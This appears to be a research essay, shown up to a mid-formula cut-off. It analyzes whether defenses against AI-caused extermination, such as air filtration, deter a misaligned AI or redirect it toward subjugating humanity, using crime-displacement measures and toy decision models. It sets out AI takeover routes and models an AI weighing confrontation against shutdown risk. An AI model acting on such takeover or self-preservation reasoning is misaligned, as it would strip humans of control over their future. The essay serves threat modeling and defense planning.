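# Whether defenses against AI extermination redirect a hostile AI toward disempowerment

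## Two ways an AI could take control, and the defenses against each

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers did not intend and would not accept. A common view in writing on catastrophic AI risk is that a very capable misaligned system would try to take control of the world from humans, because control helps with almost any goal. It could do this by killing most people, or by bringing living people under its power through force, threats, hacking or persuasion. People can build defenses against both methods, but an AI that can plan a takeover can also change its plan. A defense against one method might therefore stop the takeover, or it might only lead the AI to use the other method.

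Air filtration is one example of the problem. In October, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, named the teams for a program called BREATHE (CMM, *Researchers Named to Advance IAQ, Smart Buildings*, 2025). The teams are building sensors that recognize pathogens in indoor air and software that responds with measures such as extra ventilation. ARPA-H has initially committed up to $156 million over five years (ARPA-H, *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*). The goal, as Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times, is for buildings to fight disease the way they fight fires, though a floating pathogen is much harder to identify than smoke and all four teams face major engineering challenges.

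The agency has asthma, allergies and flu in mind rather than AI, but similar machinery would also blunt an engineered pandemic. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, examined three near-worst-case outbreaks: one that spreads fast, one that spreads before anyone shows symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. It concluded that physical defenses against all three are plausible, and that single governments could afford investments that would help. It also assumed that officials would act quickly and the public would comply, which is optimistic.

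If a government completed such a program, with clean air in every large building and a respirator for every essential worker, a misaligned AI's plan to release an engineered pathogen and take over from the survivors would fail. The AI might decide that no other plan is worth trying, in which case the defenses would have prevented a takeover. Or it might seize military and government systems instead. The defenses would still have saved a great many lives, but humans would have lost control of their future.

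In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that biodefense could work as "deterrence by denial", because biological weapons become less appealing to future AI systems if they are unlikely to succeed. His suggestion covers only biological weapons and leaves open what an AI would do once they look unappealing.

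### What counts as a takeover, and how one can end

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions and outside the control of any other human group, so a general's coup with an obedient AI does not count. Neither does power that AIs gain by trading with humans, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. The definition applies regardless of the method or who survives, so it covers both a takeover by plague and one by blackmail.

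*Extermination* is an AI takeover that kills all or nearly all humans. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Subjugation* is the route to disempowerment in which the AI takes control by force, threat, hacking or persuasion, without mass killing.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the lines more finely, with three endpoints:

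- Human extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse, in which humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, although some people may still be alive.
- Permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course along with every realistic means of getting it back, possibly while people live on in material comfort.

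These can overlap, but none of them guarantees the others. Extermination is slightly broader than extinction here, since it includes a catastrophe that leaves scattered survivors.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that disempowerment must be permanent, so dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of human control is not enough. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Only the second kind amounts to disempowerment. Gruetzemacher adds that these incidents need not end in extinction and could range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity.

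Disempowerment also varies in kind. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, where AIs hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent lives, even to find food and shelter; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Permanent disenfranchisement is the core of disempowerment. Domination and incapacitation may or may not accompany it, so a disempowered population could be comfortable or starving. Bales is cautious about how likely any of this is, because the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AIs, and the case for expecting AIs to become that powerful is speculative.

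With several bad endpoints, progress against one of them is easy to misread. Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe as the union of their three events,

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}},$$

so avoiding catastrophe means avoiding every one of them. It follows that a measure which lowers the probability of extinction lowers the probability of $E$ only to the extent that the futures it rescues do not land in collapse or disempowerment. Hence Sienicki and Sienicki's warning: blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from that pathway, but nobody should make claims about overall risk before examining the alternative routes.

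They describe a second trap. If a measure mainly prevents catastrophes from which humanity could have recovered, the average chance of recovery across the remaining catastrophes falls, even though total risk has fallen too. This follows from arithmetic and needs no adversary. Many of the pathways that Sienicki and Sienicki consider involve no hostile intent; humans might, for instance, delegate decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back. But if an AI is hostile, closing one route can also make the others more likely than they were before, because the AI now has a reason to choose them.

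### Why people might die

Redwood Research gives three main reasons why a takeover might kill people.

A strategy that kills large numbers of people might raise an AI's chance of taking control, or help it keep power afterwards if humans still pose some threat. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people.

People may also die as a by-product of industrial expansion. AIs that held all power might build on such a scale that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and material. Whether humans survived would depend on whether the AIs cared enough to work around them. Redwood Research thinks this would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, so even slight concern for humans could be enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were extremely impatient, or if rival AIs were racing one another and could not coordinate.

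Finally, the AI may want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death. Humans are prominent in the training of AI systems, so a misaligned system might develop strange preferences about them. Redwood Research considers this unlikely to be a large factor but does not dismiss it.

An AI could also have reasons to kill fewer people. Redwood Research mentions that doing so might help it keep human allies through a transitional period.

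Defenses against weapons mainly help against an AI that kills people in order to take control. Redwood Research does not say this, but the timing implies it. Respirators, shelters and vaccines protect people from a weapon while the contest is undecided and humans can still run the equipment. The dangerous industrial expansion comes after the AI holds effectively all power. It requires no pathogen, and by then the AI controls the electricity that powers the filters. The same defenses would seriously hinder an AI that simply wanted people dead, but they would be only a minor obstacle once it had won.

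So a defense that stops an AI from taking power by killing people does not guarantee that they survive afterward. The AI might subjugate humanity first and let its factories kill everyone later. Redwood Research's definition of extinction allows for this delay, since it counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. Bales notes that people who care about humanity's continued existence now make many of the important decisions, and that disenfranchisement removes this safeguard. The filters in the opening example turn extermination into lasting disempowerment only if the AI has some reason to leave people alive once its power is secure.

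### Which defenses work against which route

Several existing schemes sort defenses by technology or by scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups societal resilience measures by the risk they address, such as biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, or manipulation, and notes that some target a specific risk while others apply broadly. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, posted on the forum LessWrong, otto.barten proposes defenses for particular domains (cybersecurity, biosecurity, physical infrastructure), along with alignment checks and monitoring, and tools that help humans decide well. *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World* describes four paths to takeover, including one in which humans hand over power willingly, and argues that they call for somewhat different mitigations. Against an opponent that can change its method, it is more useful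 to sort defenses by the method they obstruct.

*Lethality-specific defenses* mainly make mass killing harder. One example is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that it filters out 99% of incoming particles and keeps for 20 years on a shelf. Patel and colleagues consider shelters that hold filtered air at positive pressure so that contaminated air cannot leak in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists another defense of this kind, stockpiles of medical countermeasures.

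*Control-specific defenses* mainly make subjugation harder. Examples include military command systems that an intruder cannot hack and local authorities that can keep governing after the capital has fallen. To guard against gradual disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that societies retain human expertise, independent infrastructure and decision rights that people can actually contest. These would also make a country harder to capture quickly.

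*General defenses* work against both routes. One is alignment, because an AI that does not want control will not seek it by any means. Another is catching a hostile AI before it acts. A third is the ability to cut off what the AI runs on, since without electricity it can't kill people or rule them. Gruetzemacher proposes that humans keep a physical means of shutting down large-scale power generation that no cyberattack can bypass.

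The defenses against the two routes overlap. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a rogue AI might not have to release a pathogen, because the threat alone would give it a very strong negotiating position against anyone trying to shut it down. A population with good respirators is harder to blackmail this way, so biodefense also obstructs one form of subjugation, though it does nothing against hacking or persuasion.

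Robots raise a similar difficulty. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure keeps renewing a cryptographic authorization, enforced in the hardware. This would defend against extermination as well as control, because robots that can police a city can also massacre its inhabitants. Emergency food supplies are even harder to classify. They protect against mass death by keeping people alive when supply chains collapse, but Gruetzemacher values this kind of resilience because leaders are more likely to shut down power or networks if they expect the public to survive, which makes a shutdown a credible threat against any AI attempting a takeover.

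How broad a defense is also depends on the opponent. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises wariness of narrow countermeasures and a search for broad-spectrum ones. A respirator meets that standard very well because it works against airborne pathogens in general, but it is still a narrow defense against an AI that can abandon biological attacks altogether.

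### The forward, reverse and spending questions

The *forward question* is how many of the AIs that would have killed turn to subjugation, and how many give up, when a defense makes killing harder. Gruetzemacher expects resilience to deter, because an AI planning a takeover would be less certain of success. But the same framework is also meant to block the attacks that work reliably, so that an AI has to fall back on uncertain ones, such as manipulating humans. An AI that has to persuade people may still win, even though the defense changed its method as intended.

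The *reverse question* is whether a defense that makes subjugation harder leads the AI to kill people it would otherwise have kept alive. A government that nobody can hack, threaten or persuade might make a takeover hopeless, but it might also make its population an obstacle that the AI prefers to remove.

The *spending question* is what an extra unit of money buys, whether spent on filters, secure command systems or alignment research, once the AI's response is taken into account. Redwood Research doubts that moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill should much change what anyone does. That seems right for someone who works on general defenses, which reduce the chance of takeover by either route, but it is harder to accept for a funder choosing between respirators and hardened command systems. The two may push an AI in opposite directions, in which case the better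 buy depends on how strongly each one pushes and how much worse extermination is than disempowerment.

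## What displacement is and how it is measured

Criminologists have long studied *displacement*, in which an attacker who meets an obstacle to one attack makes a different one. For example, if a city puts more police on one street corner, the drug dealers there may move two streets away rather than stop dealing.

How much displacement to expect depends partly on why people commit crimes. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) contrasts rational choice theory with theories that trace crime to conditions such as unemployment or a criminal subculture. Locks and patrols don't remove those conditions, so under the latter theories a blocked offender will look for another opportunity. Under rational choice theory, an offender weighs effort, risk and reward, and may decide that the next-best crime is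 not worth committing. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, used this theory to analyze displacement through the opportunities, costs and benefits that each type of crime offers. Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them.

A misaligned AI that wants control fits parts of both views. An air filter does not change what the AI wants, but the AI still compares its remaining options, which include doing nothing.

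### Which kinds apply to an AI

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, lists five kinds:

- Temporal: offenders commit the crime at another time.
- Spatial: they move to another place.
- Target: they choose another type of victim or property.
- Tactical: they use another method.
- Offense: they commit another type of crime.

If an AI abandons a plan to use a pathogen and seizes military command systems instead, it has changed its method but still aims for control. This is tactical displacement from the AI's perspective, but for the victims it is closer to a change of offense, because living under an AI's rule is a different harm from dying. Both descriptions apply whether the AI shifts from killing to subjugation (*forward displacement*) or from subjugation to killing (*reverse displacement*).

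An AI can change its timing or target without changing its route. It might wait until people's respirators have worn out, or hack a second government after the first has secured its networks. Spatial displacement barely applies, because an AI that wants effectively all power cannot settle for the unprotected parts of the world.

The guide does not count it as displacement when new offenders replace arrested ones. By the same rule, if engineers shut down one hostile AI and a different one later attempts a takeover by hacking, the second attempt is not displacement.

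### When displacement helps, and when protection spreads

Displacement can still leave people better off. The criminologists Barr and Pease argued in 1990 that it can be benign or malign, and that the authorities might steer crime toward a less harmful pattern. Displacement is benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when a robber turns to petty theft. It can also be benign when fewer crimes are displaced than prevented, as in an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing in which a scheme prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another. It is malign when it makes matters worse, for instance by moving crime onto children or the elderly.

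If disempowerment is less bad than extermination, displacement is benign when an AI subjugates people instead of killing them, and malign when it kills them instead of subjugating them. "Benign" means only that the resulting harm is the lesser of the two.

Protecting one target can also make unprotected targets safer, an effect that criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. After a police crackdown on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, for example, the surrounding areas also improved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, this happens because offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends and because they come to think the rewards no longer justify the effort.

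Respirators have a similar spillover because they also protect against blackmail, and this protection doesn't depend on what the AI believes. But some of the diffusion in crime occurs because offenders overestimate a scheme's reach, and a very capable AI would probably make that mistake less often than a burglar.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Measuring displacement takes crime counts from three places: the protected area (A), a neighboring area where the crime might go (B), and a control area that the scheme should not affect (C). Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure that combines them, the weighted displacement quotient. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula, in which 0 marks the period before the scheme and 1 the period after:

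$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

The top line is the change in the neighboring area, and the bottom line is the change in the protected area, each relative to the control area.

Suppose crimes in the protected area fall from 100 to 60, crimes in the neighboring area rise from 100 to 120, and crimes in the control area stay at 200. The numerator is 120/200 − 100/200 = 0.1 and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2, so the quotient is −0.5. The scheme prevented 40 crimes in the protected area, but 20 more occurred in the neighboring area, so half the gain was displaced.

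This result depends on crime in the control area. If crime there had risen from 200 to 240, the neighboring area's rise from 100 to 120 would only have matched the general trend. The numerator would be 120/240 − 100/200 = 0, so the quotient would also be 0, which means no displacement.

When a scheme has reduced crime in the protected area, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates diffusion. If the quotient is between −1 and 0, displacement cancels part of the gain. Below −1, the neighboring area loses more than the protected area gains. Above 1, the neighboring area benefits more than the protected one.

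The quotient is simple to calculate, but its value depends on which areas and periods the evaluator chooses. Cahill applied it to public housing redevelopment, using rings that reached 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The Washington, D.C. sites consistently showed diffusion, while the results from Milwaukee were mixed. Cahill treats the quotient as a descriptive sign that displacement may be present, not as a measure of its absolute size. Bowers and Johnson studied British burglary prevention schemes and found that diffusion was the more likely result where crime had fallen.

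### What the crime-prevention reviews found

The broadest review is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). It covers situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing the surroundings, for example with better locks, cameras or street closures. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. These yielded 574 observations, and two reviewers independently recorded whether each was consistent with either effect. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies where they could compare overall gains and losses, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the scheme's benefit.

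The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by kind, with counts that add up to 572 rather than 574:

| Kind | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

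Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the spatial case, which has the least bearing on AI. Across the other four kinds combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Changes of method are the closest match to an AI's change of route, but only 49 examinations covered them, and evaluators rarely designed studies to detect them. One exception is a 2004 study by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield of a scheme that restricted access to the backs of houses. Burglars began to enter more often through the front, but burglary in the area fell substantially.

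Later reviews pooled effect sizes instead of counting results, but nearly all measured crime moving to nearby places. Bowers and colleagues found 44 studies of policing focused on particular areas, 16 of which had enough data to combine. They used odds ratios, where a value above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. Because some studies allowed several comparisons, they calculated a best case and a worst case. In the best case, the ratio was 1.39 in the policed areas and 1.14 in the areas around them. In the worst case, the ratios were 1.15 and 1.04, the second of which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Neither case shows crime rising nearby on average.

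Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in the small places where crime concentrates. Of 40 tests for effects on nearby areas, 29 leaned toward diffusion of benefits and 11 toward displacement. Only one of those 11, from a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant. On average, benefits diffused slightly to nearby areas (0.086 standard deviations).

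The pattern also holds for larger areas and more recent work. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots and found that displacement was uncommon. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) combined 59 tests of policing aimed at problems such as vandalism and public drinking, and found that reductions in crime spilled over into surrounding areas. In Dallas, violent crime in the targeted hot spots fell by an average of 11% in the first year, with no evidence that it had moved elsewhere (*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, 2025).

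There are exceptions. In a randomized trial across 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, intensive policing displaced more property crime than it prevented on the targeted streets, although Braga and colleagues suspect that the treatment also affected neighboring control streets. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025) calls the literature inconclusive. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) found that the hot spots policing it analyzed was unlikely to have displaced much crime within a kilometer, but could not rule out small effects. That policing had no significant effect on crime, so there may have been little to displace.

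Displacement is also easy to miss. Barr and Pease, whom Braga and colleagues quote, warned that some displaced crime will fall outside the areas and types of crime under study, or will scatter so widely that it can't be distinguished from normal variation. They concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue".

Even so, the reviews give good reason to reject the idea that blocked offenders always find another crime, but they are a weaker guide to how often an AI would switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement depends largely on the offender's motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and opportunities. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, but career criminals are more likely to persist and to learn new skills. An AI that wants to control the world has a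 strong motive, and it may already know a lot about hacking and persuasion. Its rate of displacement could therefore be well above the average for crime. Terrorist groups are probably a closer comparison.

### The forward and reverse rates

The displacement quotient has a natural counterpart for AI, although criminologists did not design it for that purpose. For a lethality-specific defense, such as air filtration, the *forward rate* is

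$$f = \frac{\text{rise in the probability of disempowerment}}{\text{fall in the probability of extermination}}.$$

For a control-specific defense, such as a secure military command system, the *reverse rate* is

$$r = \frac{\text{rise in the probability of extermination}}{\text{fall in the probability of disempowerment}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters cut the probability of extermination from 10% to 6% while the probability of disempowerment rises from 10% to 12%. Then $f$ is 2/4, or 0.5. As in the crime example, half the gain is displaced, and the total probability of takeover falls from 20% to 18%. Now suppose that secure command systems cut the probability of disempowerment from 10% to 5% but raise the probability of extermination from 10% to 11%. Then $r$ is 1/5, or 0.2. The two rates describe different defenses, so neither can be calculated from the other.

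The sign of $f$ is the reverse of the quotient's, so a positive $f$ means displacement and a negative $f$ means diffusion. If $f$ is 1, the filters save lives but leave the total probability of takeover unchanged. The value of $f$ could exceed 1 if people who felt safe behind their filters became careless about hacking.

Each rate compares two possible futures, one with the defense and one without it, so nobody can calculate it from a record of past takeovers. Comparing the risk before and after the filters went in would be misleading, because AI systems might have become more capable in the meantime and raised both probabilities. There is no control area to show that trend, so any estimate of $f$ or $r$ depends on assumptions about the AI's goals, knowledge and abilities.

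### What can look like displacement, or hide it

*Deterrence* means that the AI makes no attempt, because every available attack looks worse to it than refraining. If filters deter every AI that would otherwise have killed, $f$ is zero, but it is also zero if those AIs all attempt subjugation and fail, because $f$ measures outcomes rather than attempts. The second case is more dangerous, because failed attempts can kill many people and an AI that has already switched to subjugation once may succeed next time.

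Observers who stop watching too soon can mistake delay for deterrence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new methods, so crime falls at least for a while. The burglars who switched to front doors did not do so immediately. An AI that cannot release a pathogen this year might spend two years preparing to seize command systems. In that case $f$ would be zero over one year but could be high over five. Both probabilities therefore need to cover the same period, and it must be long enough for the AI to try something else. If the AI waits and then kills people anyway, the defense has given humans time in which they might detect it, but has not lowered the long-run probability of extermination.

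An AI might also have planned all along to subdue people first and kill them later. If it seizes power after a country installs filters, the filters displaced nothing, because the AI would have done the same without them, though an observer could easily blame them for its choice of method. If the filters did cause the AI to switch methods but it still kills everyone after securing power, displacement has occurred, but the case adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of $f$.

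## When a defense deters an AI and when it only redirects it

The forward rate depends on what an AI does after a defense blocks its first plan. A small choice model with invented numbers illustrates what would lead the AI to give up and what would lead it to try something else.

Suppose an AI can attempt extermination, attempt subjugation, or refrain from both. It does not care whether people live or die, so taking control is worth 1 to it by either route. A failed attempt is worth 0. Refraining is worth 0.30, because an AI that stays under human control may still get part of what it wants. The AI gets one attempt and knows its odds. It picks the option with the highest expected payoff, which for an attempt equals the chance of success.

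Governments then install air filters and hand out respirators, which cuts the chance of a successful lethal takeover by 40 percentage points. Whether this deters the AI or only redirects it toward disempowerment depends on the AI.

### The same filters against three AIs

A weaker AI has a 0.60 chance of taking over by killing people and a 0.25 chance of subjugating them. Without the filters, it attempts extermination. The filters reduce its chance of taking over by killing to 0.20 and leave its chance of subjugating people at 0.25. Both are less than the 0.30 it gets from refraining, so it attempts neither and $f$ is 0.

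For a middle AI, the filters cut the chance that killing succeeds from 0.75 to 0.35, while subjugation has a 0.40 chance of success. The AI prefers attempting subjugation to refraining, so it switches. The probability of extermination falls by 0.75 and the probability of disempowerment rises by 0.40, which makes $f$ about 0.53. The filters don't deter this AI, but they reduce the total chance of a takeover by almost half because the AI has to use a method that works less often.

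Without the filters, a stronger AI could take power by killing people with probability 0.90, or by subjugating them with probability 0.85. The filters cut the first probability to 0.50, so the AI switches to subjugation, and its chance of success falls only from 0.90 to 0.85.

| AI | Killing, before and after | Subjugation | Choice after the filters | Chance of takeover, before and after | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
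| Weaker | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.25 | Refrains | 0.60 → 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.75 → 0.35 | 0.40 | Subjugation | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Stronger | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.85 | Subjugation | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.94 |

For an AI that switches, $f$ is its chance of success by subjugation divided by its original chance of success by killing. In this version of the model, $f$ can't exceed 1, because an AI with better odds by subjugation would have tried subjugation from the start.

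The outcome also depends on how strong the defense is. If the filters had cut the middle AI's lethal chance only to 0.45, it would still have tried to kill people but succeeded less often. Then $f$ would be 0 even though the AI was neither deterred nor redirected. Slightly better filters that cut that chance below 0.40 would replace a 0.45 chance of extermination with a 0.40 chance of disempowerment. Improving the filters further would not change what this AI does.

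### Why a wider capability gap makes deterrence harder

A defense deters an AI in this model only if it leaves every route worse than refraining:

$$\max(p_E,\ p_S) < v$$

Here $p_E$ and $p_S$ are the chances of success by killing and by subjugation once the defense is in place, and $v$ is the value of refraining.

The filters met this condition against the weaker AI only because subjugation was already worse for it than refraining. To deter the middle AI, governments would need slightly better filters, because a 0.35 chance of success by killing still beats refraining. They would also have to cut its chance of subjugating people by more than 0.10. To deter the stronger AI, they would have to cut its chance of success by more than a further 0.20 for killing and 0.55 for subjugation.

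The *capability gap* is how far an AI's power to win a conflict exceeds humanity's power to resist. A wider gap gives the AI more routes to power and a better chance of success on each. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith compares an AI's best option for seizing power with its best option that leaves humans in charge. The comparison depends on how much the AI likes the peaceful option, how much it values power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get power, and how badly it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Carlsmith argues that the last two factors hardly matter if the AI can take over very easily in many different ways, because it can find a way it doesn't mind and will probably succeed.

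If a failed attempt would leave an AI worse off, the same defense can deter a weaker AI but only redirect a stronger one. Suppose failure is worth −0.5 to the AI instead of 0, perhaps because humans would then delete it and undo its work. Once the filters are in place, attempting subjugation is worth 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the middle AI, which now refrains. The attempt is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775 to the stronger AI, which goes ahead.

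otto.barten puts the defender's problem more starkly in what the LessWrong post calls the "single domain theorem": if offense wins in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. This is right about the stronger AI. It is too pessimistic about the weaker one, because it treats each domain as simply won or lost. The weaker AI still has a one-in-four chance of subjugating humanity, and it leaves that chance alone because refraining is worth more.

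Nobody knows in advance how wide the gap will be. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligent AI an overwhelming advantage. He also finds this far from obvious, because other AIs, only somewhat weaker, would already be working on security and oversight. If a planner considers the three AIs in the model equally likely, the filters cut the expected probability of extermination from 0.75 to 0 and raise that of disempowerment from 0 to 0.42, so $f$ is about 0.56. If the planner gives the stronger AI an 80% chance and each of the others 10%, $f$ is 0.84. Much of the disagreement about displacement may therefore be disagreement about how powerful a hostile AI would be.

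### How a defense could raise the chance of takeover

The analysis so far has assumed that an AI loses nothing by attempting to exterminate or disempower humanity. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists several downsides of attacking: the attacker spends resources on weapons, damages things it hoped to seize, and risks a counterattack. The downsides may not be equal for extermination and disempowerment. Disempowerment might be more demanding because the AI has to watch, supply or bargain with billions of living people.

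Suppose killing succeeds with probability 0.70 and carries a penalty of 0.05, while subjugation succeeds with probability 0.80 and carries a penalty of 0.20. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, killing is worth 0.65 and subjugation 0.60, so the AI attempts extermination even though subjugation is more likely to work. If filters then cut the chance of success by killing to 0.50, killing is worth only 0.45, and the AI switches to subjugation. Its expected payoff falls from 0.65 to 0.60, but the probability of a takeover rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The forward rate is 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14.

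A defense can raise the chance of takeover only if subjugation is more reliable than killing and has a higher cost to the AI. The increase cannot exceed the difference in cost between the two routes, which is 0.15 here.

An attack's downsides can also help deter an AI. If they took 0.10 off the value of killing for the middle AI and 0.15 off the value of subjugation, each would be worth only 0.25 once the filters were in place, and that AI would refrain.

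### What an AI gains by refraining

The value of refraining, set here at 0.30, matters as much as any of the odds. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) offers a way to derive this value from the risk that humans will shut the AI down.

In Saklakov's model, an AI earns one unit of reward for each time step that it keeps running. It values each later step at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so a patient AI has a $\gamma$ close to 1. While humans are in charge, they shut it down with probability $p$ at each step. Cooperating forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. If the AI confronts humans instead, it pays a one-time cost $C$ and is safe from the next step onward, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) - C$. It confronts when $C$ is below

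$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, this comes to 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk. A less patient AI, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would give up only 3.74 steps' worth even to escape a 10% risk. If the risk were 1%, it would not choose confrontation even if that meant giving up no reward.

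Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and does not distinguish between killing and subjugation, so this model alone says nothing about displacement. But its two values can fill in the missing number. For the patient AI, cooperating is worth 50.25 and secure control is worth 99, so refraining is worth 50.25/99, or about 0.51 on a scale where success is 1. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and attempts are otherwise free, the same calculation for other risks gives these choices once the filters are in place:

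| Shutdown risk per step | Value of refraining | Weaker AI | Middle AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |
| 1% | 0.51 | Refrains | Refrains | Subjugation |
| 2.4% | 0.30 | Refrains | Subjugation | Subjugation |
| 10% | 0.09 | Subjugation | Subjugation | Subjugation |

The same filters deter every AI in the top row and none in the bottom row, though in the top row even the stronger AI would have refrained without them. At a 10% risk, the weaker AI takes its one-in-four chance because it has so little to lose, and its $f$ rises from 0 to 0.42.

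Early misaligned AIs would plausibly be near the bottom of that table. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have much hope of a takeover should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. otto.barten argues that such an AI might rationally attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance.

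Human fear can make this worse. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other, where an attack aims to disempower the other side permanently. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other. Any numbers in the same order would give the same result.

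Filters could make an attack on unsuspecting humans worth less to the AI than the 3,000 it gets from peace in this game. But humans would still gain by disabling the AI, and an AI that expects them to do so gets nothing by holding back. Saklakov similarly finds that if an AI would gain or even break even by confronting humans, no stable peace exists, because humans who know this will shut it down first. In practice, a reliable way to shut down an AI discourages an attack by lowering the AI's chance of winning, but it also makes refraining worth less if the AI expects humans to use it soon.

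Threats don't solve this problem. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment provides no extra deterrence when humans already intend to destroy or disable the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Filters work by making the attack fail, so they don't depend on a threat.

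### Paying an AI to refrain

If threats add little, humans could instead make peace more attractive. This discourages both killing and subjugation, because the AI compares each with peace. With the filters in place, raising the value of peace from 0.30 to just above 0.40 would deter the middle AI. Without them, the value would have to exceed 0.75. For the stronger AI, it would have to exceed 0.85 with the filters and 0.90 without them. The filters therefore greatly reduce how attractive peace must be to deter the middle AI, even though on their own they only redirect it. They make little difference to how attractive it must be for the stronger one.

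Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. Trade creates new value, so peace becomes worth more to both sides, and an AI with wealth has something a court can take away. They are much less hopeful about a bare right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans lose whatever such a right gives the AI, so they have an incentive to violate it, and Salib and Goldstein think the right could even make conflict more likely.

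The price of peace also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought, a research organization, therefore proposes training AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them. One suitable utility function for wealth of $w$ dollars is

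$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

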